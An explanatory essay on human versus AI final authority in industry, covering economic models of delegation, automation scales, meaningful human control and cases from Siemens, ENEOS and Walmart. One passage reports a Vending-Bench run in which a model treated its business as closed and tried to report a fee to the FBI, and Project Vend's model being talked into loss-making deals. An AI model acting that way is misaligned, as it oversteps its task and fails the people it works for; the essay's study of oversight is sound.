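# Who Has the Final Say When AI Runs Industry, and Whether Human Control Erodes Step by Step

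## What does it mean to have the final say in a factory?

Industrial AI is the use of machine-learning systems, including AI agents, to plan, control, design or manage the production and movement of goods. This involves operational decisions, such as which order runs on which line today and when to stop a machine for service. It also involves decisions about design (what to make and how to build it) and strategy (which markets, plants and investments to choose). Having the final say, or final authority, over a decision means having the right to settle it after every other person has spoken and every system has produced its output.

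Some argue that a person must always have the final say, others that it should go to the more accurate party, whether human or machine. Some also worry that people will formally keep the final say while the decisions pass to machines, through steps that each look sensible. Most of the vocabulary for testing these claims comes from economics, engineering and moral philosophy, and is older than modern AI.

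At a hypothetical plant that assembles circuit boards, an AI system sends the production planner a schedule for eight assembly lines at 5.40 each morning. It gives each of four hundred orders a line and a start time. The first shift begins at 6.00, and no line runs until she presses "approve". This morning the system has moved an order for a maker of hospital equipment from Tuesday to Thursday, and she does not know why. The change may reflect a pattern in years of machine records that nobody at the plant has noticed, or it may be a mistake. She can approve the schedule, change it by hand or reject it, and under the plant's procedures the decision is hers.

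### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and the board in turn may do little more than approve what executives propose.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior learns the true payoffs with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and both have to spend effort to learn anything. The superior's best project is worth B to her. An informed subordinate recommends the project that suits him best, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. When the superior is informed,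 she picks her own favourite. When she is not, she does best to accept his proposal, because some of the untried projects would do real damage and choosing blind is worse than choosing his. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers the decisions she controls. The second covers the decisions he controls under her signature.

To take invented numbers, suppose the planner works out the best schedule herself on 20% of mornings, the system finds its best schedule on 90%, and α is 0.8. Her judgement then decides the schedule on 20% of mornings and the system's proposal decides it on 72%, although she holds the formal right to decide on all of them. Her expected payoff is 0.776B, against 0.2B if she refused every schedule she had not worked out herself. It is therefore rational even for a diligent planner to approve schedules she does not understand.

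In the model, the superior investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected gain from it, which is (1 − αe)B. With the numbers above, that gain is 0.28B. If the vendor improves the system until e is 0.99 and α is 0.95, it falls to about 0.06B, so the superior has less reason to check a better system. She also pays less attention to each subordinate when she has more of them. Aghion and Tirole show that when time is short and her interests are close enough to the subordinate's, she approves without looking at all.

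Not all of this carries over to software. Their main argument for giving subordinates formal authority is that people put more effort into finding good projects when nobody can overrule them, but a scheduling program's effort does not drop when the planner rejects its work. The program also has no career to advance, so α must instead stand for the gap between the objective that engineers gave it (output per hour, say) and the full set of the plant's goals. The part about information still applies in full.

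The paper also suggests how the formal right can still be useful. It distinguishes hard information, which the other party can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A schedule based on a pattern no person can see is soft information. But an uninformed superior can sometimes withhold her approval until she has hard evidence against the worst options. The planner might refuse to sign until the system lists every delivery date and shows that none breaks a contract. She still would not know which schedule was best, but she would have ruled out some terrible ones.

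It is hard to tell from outside who holds real authority. A superior may understand a proposal, dislike it slightly and let it stand, saving her interventions for important matters. She is using her authority, but in the records this looks the same as rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled. But if the planner overrode the system three times last year, the system may be an excellent scheduler, or the planner may have stopped reading its proposals.

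### Levels, stages and loops

Engineers approached the question by starting with the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and the scale of automation that grew out of their report has since been applied well beyond undersea work. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, presents the scale's ten levels in a form that applies easily to the planner's plant.

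| Level | What the computer does | At the planner's plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She builds the schedule by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | She gets every workable sequence |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | She gets three candidate schedules |
| 4 | Suggests one | She gets one schedule and enters it herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Her "approve" button starts the lines |
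| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The lines start at 6.00 unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | She gets a report after the start |
| 8 | Informs a person only on request | She has to look the schedule up |
| 9 | Informs a person only when its own criteria call for it | She hears about the changes it flags |
| 10 | Acts alone | The process has no planner |

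Cummings observes that the scale is mostly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less about how people and computers might work together. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for that authority. At level 5 the schedule needs the planner's approval, so the plant stands idle if she is stuck in traffic and can't respond. At level 6 the plant would run on the machine's plan unless she objected.

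A single level of automation can't describe the whole process, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The planner's plant may be at level 10 for the first two stages, since software counts the stock and forecasts the delays with no one watching, and at level 5 for the last two. She has formal authority over the decision, but nearly everything she could judge it by comes from the earlier stages. If the software lost the "urgent" flag on the hospital order when it merged two databases, she gives her approval without knowing that the order is urgent. Under the model, designers should set the level at each stage by its effects on the people involved. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective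 on Human in Control and AI* lists these effects as mental workload, complacency, reduced awareness of the situation and loss of skill, followed by two secondary considerations, the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome.

The more popular "loop" terms roughly match these scales. A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person approves, which means level 5 or below at the deciding and acting stages. A human is on the loop when they can intervene while the machine acts, as at levels 6 and 7. Levels 8 and 9 only barely count as on the loop, because people can't stop a machine's action if they haven't heard about it.

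"In command" is the least clear of the three terms. *Ethical AI* (Bisoi, 2025), an article for the automation trade, uses it for AI that serves purely as a tool, such as when a worker reviews a machine's grading of raw materials and always makes the final decision on their use. Its example of a human in the loop is a technician who reviews a machine's maintenance advice and may override it. Both would fall near level 4, so the labels barely distinguish them. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined the phrase more usefully in its 2019 ethics guidelines, as the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it, if at all. By that definition, a person in command chooses the level. At the plant this is probably the operations director, and the planner may have no part in it.

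Aghion and Tirole describe an economic version of being on the loop, called contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop the project later at a cost c, so she steps in only when the loss from letting it run exceeds c. If stopping a line and reloading its component reels loses two hours of output, a planner on the loop will sensibly let through any flaw that would lose less than that. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop thus changes which errors get corrected, even if that person is as alert and well informed as before.

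### When is a final say meaningful?

People debating autonomous weapons began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" because keeping an operator somewhere in the chain had turned out to guarantee very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain why in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. An operator can be present and able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. They can also lack information or options, like someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Or they can have causal power but lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or not understand what the system can actually do.

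These objections imply that a factory planner needs four things to have the final say. She needs *information* about what the schedule changes, what it is based on and what it leaves out. She needs the *competence* to tell a good schedule from a bad one and to know where this system tends to fail. She needs *time*, but four hundred orders in twenty minutes leave her three seconds for each. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person guarantees nothing when systems run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Finally, she needs the *power to act*, which includes having another schedule to run, because otherwise she can only idle the plant.

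The last condition is *freedom from penalty*, which is needed because she is an employee. If the plant records a bad schedule she approved as a system error, but records the idle hours after a rejection as her error, she faces a personal penalty on top of c whenever she intervenes. She will then let through mistakes that the firm would have wanted her to stop.

Meeting all five at once is hard because some of them conflict. Operators often decide without complete information, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. Gathering it would take a long time, which is why organisations brought in the AI.

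Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Their test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently to match if the reasons or the facts had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A scheduler that has never given a crew two shifts in a row can fail in the same way. If a rule about rest prevented the double shifts, the scheduler tracks the reason for the rule. But if demand was just too low to require them, the scheduler will start assigning them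 in the first busy month.

The second condition is *tracing*. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), this means that what the system does, what it can do and what it might cause must be traceable to a designer or user who properly understands the system, both morally and technically. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but is answerable for the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to several people at once. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the cockpit systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers ought to build systems that permit this check. If the planner agreed to approve schedules she has no way to examine, part of the responsibility for a bad one traces back to that agreement, and part to the managers and designers who set up the job that way.

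Neither condition requires the planner to decide anything. The reasons that a system tracks may belong to its designers or to legislators, so a plant could meet both conditions while its planner had no real say. The two philosophers concede that it could also meet them while pursuing bad goals. The time span of the reasons matters too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a system can fully follow a person's immediate intentions and still fail the longer-term ones. For example, the scheduler might ship all of Friday's orders, as the planner asked, by always giving the difficult boards to the same crew. Eventually, nobody else at the plant would know how to build them.

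### Authority before AI

People disputed whose reasons count in a factory long before anyone automated a schedule. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, became a gang boss at the Midvale steelworks in Philadelphia around 1880. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he recalled that the workmen really ran the shop, even if the bosses thought otherwise. The foremen had formal authority, but the machinists had much of the real authority because they knew how long a job took and the foremen did not. To get that information, Taylor had engineers time the work with stopwatches and run experiments on cutting speeds. A separate planning office, from which the planner's job descends, then gave each worker written instructions a day ahead, stating what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

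Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, wrote the best-known critical account of this history in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He described it as the separation of conception from execution, in which managers collect the knowledge of a craft, keep it to themselves, and use it to direct cheaper workers through each step. He assumes rather too readily that factories did what Taylor proposed. Andrew Friedman objected in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often leave skilled workers wide discretion because it secures their cooperation.

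After the Second World War, engineers had two promising ways to automate a metal-cutting tool. With record-playback, a machinist cut the first part by hand while a device recorded the movements so the machine could repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing. The US Air Force funded numerical control's development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and record-playback declined. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from the shop floor. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves that hardly any machinist could cut by hand for a device to record.

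Noble is more persuasive on what happened once the machines arrived. The programs contained errors and the metal varied, so machinists kept a hand on the dial that slowed the cutter, and this gave them back some of the real authority they had lost to the tape. In the late 1960s, General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, began a trial that let machinists organise much of their own work around the new machines. Managers ended it in the mid-1970s because, Noble argues, it had given the workers more authority than the company was willing to share.

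## Which industrial decisions do AI systems make today?

As of late 2026, AI systems take part in operational, design and strategic decisions, but firms give them widely varying authority. At least two plants let software adjust their processes without human approval. Chip designers can leave an agent working overnight. In boardrooms, AI mostly advises, and some of its best-known appointments look like publicity. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell or use these systems, and few outsiders have checked their figures.

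### Operational decisions

Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, uses a scheduler similar to the one at the hypothetical circuit-board plant. Planners there used to weigh capacity, materials, delivery dates and production lines from experience. According to an October 2026 Siemens press release, an AI agent now generates several production scenarios when new orders arrive and shows planners how each would affect a set of performance measures. A digital twin of the whole factory tests the proposals before they reach the real lines. Siemens puts the possible savings at "up to 20 percent", which is a maximum rather than a measured average.

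Siemens did not say in the release who approves the plan. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a report from the German news agency dpa, says that a person does, settling it in dialogue with AI agents. Levy (2026), in *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with a person"), said the same on the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, without naming a source. If they are right, the agent cannot put a plan into effect by itself.

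This is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale, because the planner picks from a few options. Unlike the hypothetical planner, she also has a test of each option. She doesn't need to understand why the agent moved an order if she can see that the twin predicts no late deliveries. But the twin only tests for what its builders modelled. If the agent and the twin both rely on the same wrong stock record, a plan can pass the test and still fail on the shop floor. The planner also sees only the scenarios that the agent generated.

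Siemens wants to automate factories further. In January 2026 Siemens and NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Erlangen factory would be the first blueprint for "fully AI-driven" factories. They described an "AI Brain" that continuously analyses a factory's digital twin, tests improvements virtually and turns the successful ones into changes on the shop floor. Siemens' web page for the partnership, *Bringing AI to the physical world*, lists among the goals digital twins that optimise "without human intervention". *Siemens introduces AI agents for industrial automation*, a press release reprinted by Analytics Insight, uses the same phrase for agents that carry out entire processes. Cedrik Neike, a member of Siemens' managing board, told dpa that companies had so far been able to automate 30 or 40% of a factory, and that AI makes 70 or 80% possible.

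The assurance that a person decides describes Erlangen in October 2026 and doesn't promise that this will continue, so the aim doesn't contradict it. Siemens could move the plant to level 6 with the same agent and twin by letting every plan that passed the test go ahead unless a planner objected.

Quality inspection at Erlangen already involves people less. A vision system checks the circuit boards for defects. Whenever a board's design changed, staff used to stop production for several hours to teach the system by hand what a good board looked like, according to dpa. Now AI generates realistic images of good and faulty boards from the digital twin, and the system learns from these before production starts. The software judges the individual boards, so people influence the results mostly through how they set it up. Siemens counts more than 100 AI algorithms in use at the plant, across production,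 logistics, inspection and maintenance, so the planning agent is only a small part of the AI there.

BMW used a digital twin differently at its plant in Debrecen, Hungary, where it let people test their own plans but could not make changes itself. Levy reports that BMW and Nvidia built the twin before production began, and that specialists used it to test the equipment layout, the robots' work and the logistics.

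The clearest case of an AI system acting without approval is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning system from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has adjusted the valves instead. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that engineers built from the plant's data.

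ENEOS handed over control of a chemical plant in stages, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. Engineers first reviewed the system's behaviour in simulation and trained it further if an action was hard to explain or had no clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. ENEOS then let the software move the valves directly. In the first test of direct control, in January and February 2022, the software ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

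ENEOS formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing (ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, 2023). At Yokogawa's 2026 conference, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reported that the system had been in routine use for more than four years, and that during the year of testing it had cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

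People at Yokkaichi still choose the target for the liquid level, and fixed rules limit what the software can do to reach it. The plant's older alarms and safety interlocks remain active. Operators can switch the AI off, but at first they hesitated to. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask if they could stop it. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They may have asked instead of switching it off themselves because they did not want to ruin a prominent trial, or because they couldn't tell whether an unexpected valve movement was useful or a mistake.

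The staff say they are now comfortable leaving the software in charge and that they learn from watching it. They also say they could simply return to normal operation if anything went wrong. But normal operation used to mean a person adjusting these two valves every 15 minutes, so switching the software off is a good safeguard only while someone at the plant can still do that well.

Yokogawa has since taken the method to a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the companies again trained the agents in a simulator and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. According to *Yokogawa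 Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025), the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. These are early company figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the project.

In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of CENTUM, its control system for industrial plants (Yokogawa, 2026). Before that, each plant that wanted a learning controller needed its own project. Now a plant may get the option for AI control with its next upgrade, though it may not turn it on.

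Rob McGreevy, chief product officer at the industrial software company AVEVA, expects most industrial AI to remain advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks. His forecast appears in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article that AVEVA sponsored. Controlling the Yokkaichi column and cooling Google's data centres are good examples of such tasks. According to the article, operators will also spend less time approving routine actions one by one and more time defining acceptable limits. They would then have authority over the machine's range of action but much less involvement in any particular action.

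### Design decisions

In generative design, an engineer specifies the loads a part must bear, its attachment points, the materials and the manufacturing method, and software searches for shapes that meet these requirements. In 2018 General Motors and the software company Autodesk used it to redesign a seat bracket. The software produced more than 150 valid options, and the engineers picked one that replaced eight components with a single 3D-printed piece. The companies said it was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. The bracket was a proof of concept and publicity for both companies, but it shows how people define the problem and choose among the results, while the software finds shapes that engineers would be unlikely to draw. If the engineers leave out a load, such as passengers kicking the bracket from the side, the software may remove the metal needed to withstand it.

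In chip design, software makes longer sequences of decisions. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a reinforcement-learning system to arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, and Google used its layouts in its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed how much better it was than existing tools. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that older methods often did better. The system decided only where to place the blocks, and engineers ran the overall design process.

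Siemens' Fuse agent, launched in March 2026, coordinates chip and circuit-board design by running software tools for many of its stages, from writing the first description of a circuit to the final checks before manufacture. In July Siemens (2026) announced "self-verifying" workflows for it. A language model can propose a circuit change that looks plausible but does not work, and if nobody notices, later steps build on the error. Fuse therefore checks its decisions with conventional engineering tools, such as circuit simulators, before the workflow continues. These tools calculate the result from the physics and give the same answer every time.

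Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026), a marketing post, shows how much an engineer could delegate. The engineer asks Fuse, an AI agent, to characterise a library of cells (the small standard circuits that designers use to build a chip), says it is bedtime and adds, "Resolve any issues on your own." The agent then runs the simulations, finds faults and fixes them without checking back. Siemens says that this cuts the job from weeks to days.

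This job has too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Engineers have to measure every cell at many "corners", which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. At each corner, they run a separate simulation for every pairing of how sharply the input signal changes and how much circuitry the output drives. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 cells at 20 corners, with seven values each for the input and output, need 980,000 simulations. Even before AI, engineers relied on software to run the simulations and mainly reviewed what went wrong. With Fuse, they delegate much of that review too.

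The automatic checks are much better evidence than a language model's assurance that its work is correct, but Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, points out that a deterministic tool is only as reliable as its data. Measurements from the cell library go into files that later timing tools use as given. One wrong entry can lead a timing tool to pass a design that will be too slow once manufactured, and rerunning the tool would give the same wrong answer. Correcting a finished chip means paying for a new set of masks, the stencils that print its circuits.

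The engineer who went to bed still has the final say in the sense that the agent produces files overnight, not chips, so she can inspect them in the morning and throw them away. Siemens also says that design teams can choose to use Fuse's checkpoints for human approval and its records of what the agent did. How widely they use Fuse in this way is unclear. The marketing post describes self-verifying agents as "running in production", but the press release from three days earlier says the new capabilities will come in future releases and quotes a manager at STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker, whose team was still planning to test one of the related tools.

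AI also writes the programs that run factory equipment. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens launches the Eigen Engineering Agent*, a company announcement, reports a pilot with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. One of them, the American firm Prism Systems, used the agent to create and modify control code in seconds. An engineer accepts such code once, and it then determines how a machine responds thousands of times a day.

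### Strategic decisions

Firms have delegated much less of their strategy, and the most substantial examples are in buying. Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with some suppliers of goods and services that it does not resell, such as shopping trolleys. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), an article co-written by a Walmart executive, describes the first trial. Buyers set the limits, and the chatbot bargained over payment terms and discounts. It reached agreements with 64% of the 89 suppliers in the trial, against a target of 20%. This is real delegation, because the software settled terms that bound the company. But Walmart's buyers had little time to negotiate these contracts themselves, and people still chose which suppliers to approach.

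Some companies have announced that an AI system joined their board or management. In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named an AI system called Tang Yu as the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The duties the company listed included serving as a data hub and an analytical tool, which resemble the functions of office software. In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, gave its board an AI observer, Aiden Insight, that analyses data for the directors and has no vote.

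Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said in 2014 that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL assessed life-science companies from data such as their financing, patents and clinical trials. It could not legally be a director, so in practice it was an observer. However, the firm's managing partner later said that the board had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If the board kept to this, the algorithm could veto investments despite having no formal authority. By contrast, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a formal vote on its board in 2025. The fund owns large parts of the country's energy and transport industries, but SKAI is one voter among several and cannot decide anything alone. Its influence depends more on whether the human directors tend to vote the same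 way as SKAI after seeing its analysis.

Researchers have gone further than boards by letting models run small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models a simulated vending machine, 500 dollars and the job of ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 2,200 dollars over five runs, compared with 844 for the one human who tried. But its worst run ended below the starting 500 dollars, and in another it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI.

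Anthropic, which develops Claude, repeated the idea with a real shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. In *Project Vend*, a newer Claude model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers for about a month without needing approval, while people from Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, was mostly profitable, although staff could still talk the system into bad deals. In these experiments, the owners gave software authority over a whole business, in large part because they could afford to lose it. No manufacturer has given a model similar control over a comparable share of its capital.

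### How common is AI in industry?

A 2026 survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, an American trade body, found that 66% of manufacturers use or plan to use agentic AI in their operations and that 40% expect some degree of factory autonomy by 2030, according to MIT Technology Review Insights. The first figure combines firms that already use agents with firms that only plan to, and the second is a forecast that counts any degree of autonomy.

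Official statistics give lower numbers, partly because they count only firms that already use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Large firms adopted AI earlier. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a US Census Bureau survey of firms' technology use in 2017, found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but that these firms employed about 18% of workers. Neither survey measures how much authority firms give to AI. Eurostat would count a furniture maker that uses AI only to write product descriptions the same as a chemical plant that lets AI control its valves.

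## Who should decide when the machine sees patterns that people cannot?

The AI at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi cut steam use while moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. If ENEOS had allowed only movements the operators understood, it would probably have lost much of that saving. But at another plant, an equally surprising movement might have been a fault.

Some people think decisions should go to whichever is right more often, the human or the machine. Others think people should decide even when the machine is right more often. Each view suits some industrial decisions better than others.

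### The case for the more accurate party

The best evidence for this view comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions of what people would do with those of a fixed statistical rule that used the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews Meehl's evidence and what followed. The earliest study dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

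Burgess also tested a simple cut-off of ten points against two prison psychiatrists. The rule was right for 86% of the men it classed as safe to release and 51% of those it classed as likely to violate parole. One psychiatrist was right for 85% and 30% of the men he placed in those groups, and the other for 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, while the rule gave a prediction for everyone.

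*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the rules were clearly better in 46% of the 136 comparisons, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), summarising this research, reports that experts were still less accurate when they had more information than the rule.

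Recht thinks the way Meehl set up the comparison almost guarantees this result. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps of the same age with the same vibration readings, and 300 of them fail within a month. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better. Forecasting 30% for every pump scores 0.21. A mechanic who gives half the pumps 10% and the rest 50%, on a hunch unrelated to which ones fail, scores 0.25. As long as the failure rate stays the same, no forecast based only on these readings can beat 30% on average.

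But the mechanic may have noticed something the readings leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. An expert who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to count how often experts are right when they say a case is an exception. If they do worse than the table even in those cases, he thought it best to ignore them: "always the actuary will have the final word."

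More recent results are a little more mixed. Dressel and Farid found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted better on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when people did not learn straight away whether each answer was right. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* mentions other research in which simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models. But a rule of thumb written down precisely enough to test is also a fixed rule, so this is better evidence for simplicity than for expert judgement.

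Meehl's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers, when a machine can read the data, the future resembles the past, and people judge the results by their average. He thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions. Whether a pump will fail within a month meets his conditions, but whether a company should still be making circuit boards in ten years does not. Statistical rules also become outdated. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain theirs, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

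### The case for people deciding

Even a system that predicts perfectly can choose badly if its objective leaves out something important. Suppose the scheduler at the hypothetical circuit-board plant moved the hospital's order to Thursday to save an hour of resetting the line. It may be right about the hour, but its objective gives no weight to the hospital's two-day wait. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of this kind of failure in 1960.

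Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, writes the value of an action as the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth. The machine may estimate the probabilities much better, but only the human knows what each outcome is worth, so neither can calculate the sum alone. Meehl's studies tested only the probability estimates. If the planner could list the worth of every outcome, the machine could use her list to calculate the sum without her. The argument for keeping her is that she can't write a complete list, because she often discovers what matters only when a particular schedule gets it wrong.

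She also doesn't know how far the machine's objective departs from hers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior knows α, which measures how closely the two parties' interests match. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic for AI, and asks when delegation is still rational if both the system's alignment and its accuracy are uncertain. A system with uncertain alignment may still be worth using if it is accurate enough, but accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to use it.

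Unfamiliar conditions are another reason to keep people involved. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* tells the story but warns against basing business practice on a single case. Meehl would presumably have asked how often officers dismiss real alarms. Petrov had an advantage because he knew something about war that was not in the sensor data, like someone who knew about the professor's broken leg. A factory manager without such outside knowledge may do no better than the machine when conditions change.

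People also want somebody to answer for a decision. A court can question and punish a manager, but not a scheduling program. However, a manager who signs off on what she can't assess takes the blame without having much influence. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that an algorithm's output may constrain the judgement of the person who formally decides, and that researchers know surprisingly little about how much it does. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a person with real authority, perhaps the director who chose the system and set its limits.

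A worker whom the scheduler moves to night shifts may want to argue that it got her case wrong. She needs to know the grounds for the decision, and she needs someone who will listen and can reverse it. If the decision rests on a pattern that nobody can describe, she has nothing specific to rebut, and it is little comfort to her that the system does well on average. Her case supports giving people a right of appeal to a person when a decision affects them. It doesn't by itself justify requiring a person to approve every decision in advance, including those that nobody would appeal, such as a valve setting.

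*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) suggests a compromise in which people treat an AI's output as one reason among others instead of letting it replace their judgement. This keeps them thinking about the problem, so they are less likely to lose their skills. But it may reduce accuracy, since experts with extra information have often done worse than a statistical rule alone.

### What is a human review worth?

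Suppose a machine proposes a change that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 40 with probability 0.1. If a reviewer rejects it, the result is 0. Without review, the proposal is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average.

Two numbers describe the reviewer. The false-veto rate, v, is the share of good proposals that she wrongly stops, and the catch rate, c, is the share of bad ones that she rightly stops. With her review, the proposal is worth:

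9(1 − v) − 4(1 − c)

| Reviewer | v | c | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Makes few mistakes | 0.05 | 0.7 | 7.35 |
| Makes many mistakes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The reviewer who makes many mistakes stops half of the bad proposals, but the plant would still do better without her. Her review adds 4c − 9v to the unreviewed value of 5, so it helps only if she stops bad proposals at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she stops good ones. A plant can find out whether its reviewers meet this threshold only by measuring both rates.

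More generally, if a proposal gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L, review adds:

(1 − p)Lc − pGv

As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more good proposals to spoil. If p rises to 0.99 and the stakes stay the same, review adds 0.4c − 9.9v. The reviewer with v = 0.05 and c = 0.7, who used to add 2.35 per proposal, now subtracts about 0.2. But if the rare bad proposal loses 400 instead of 40, she adds 2.3 again. The machine's accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide who should have the final say, because even a very accurate machine may need a reviewer if its few mistakes could be disastrous.

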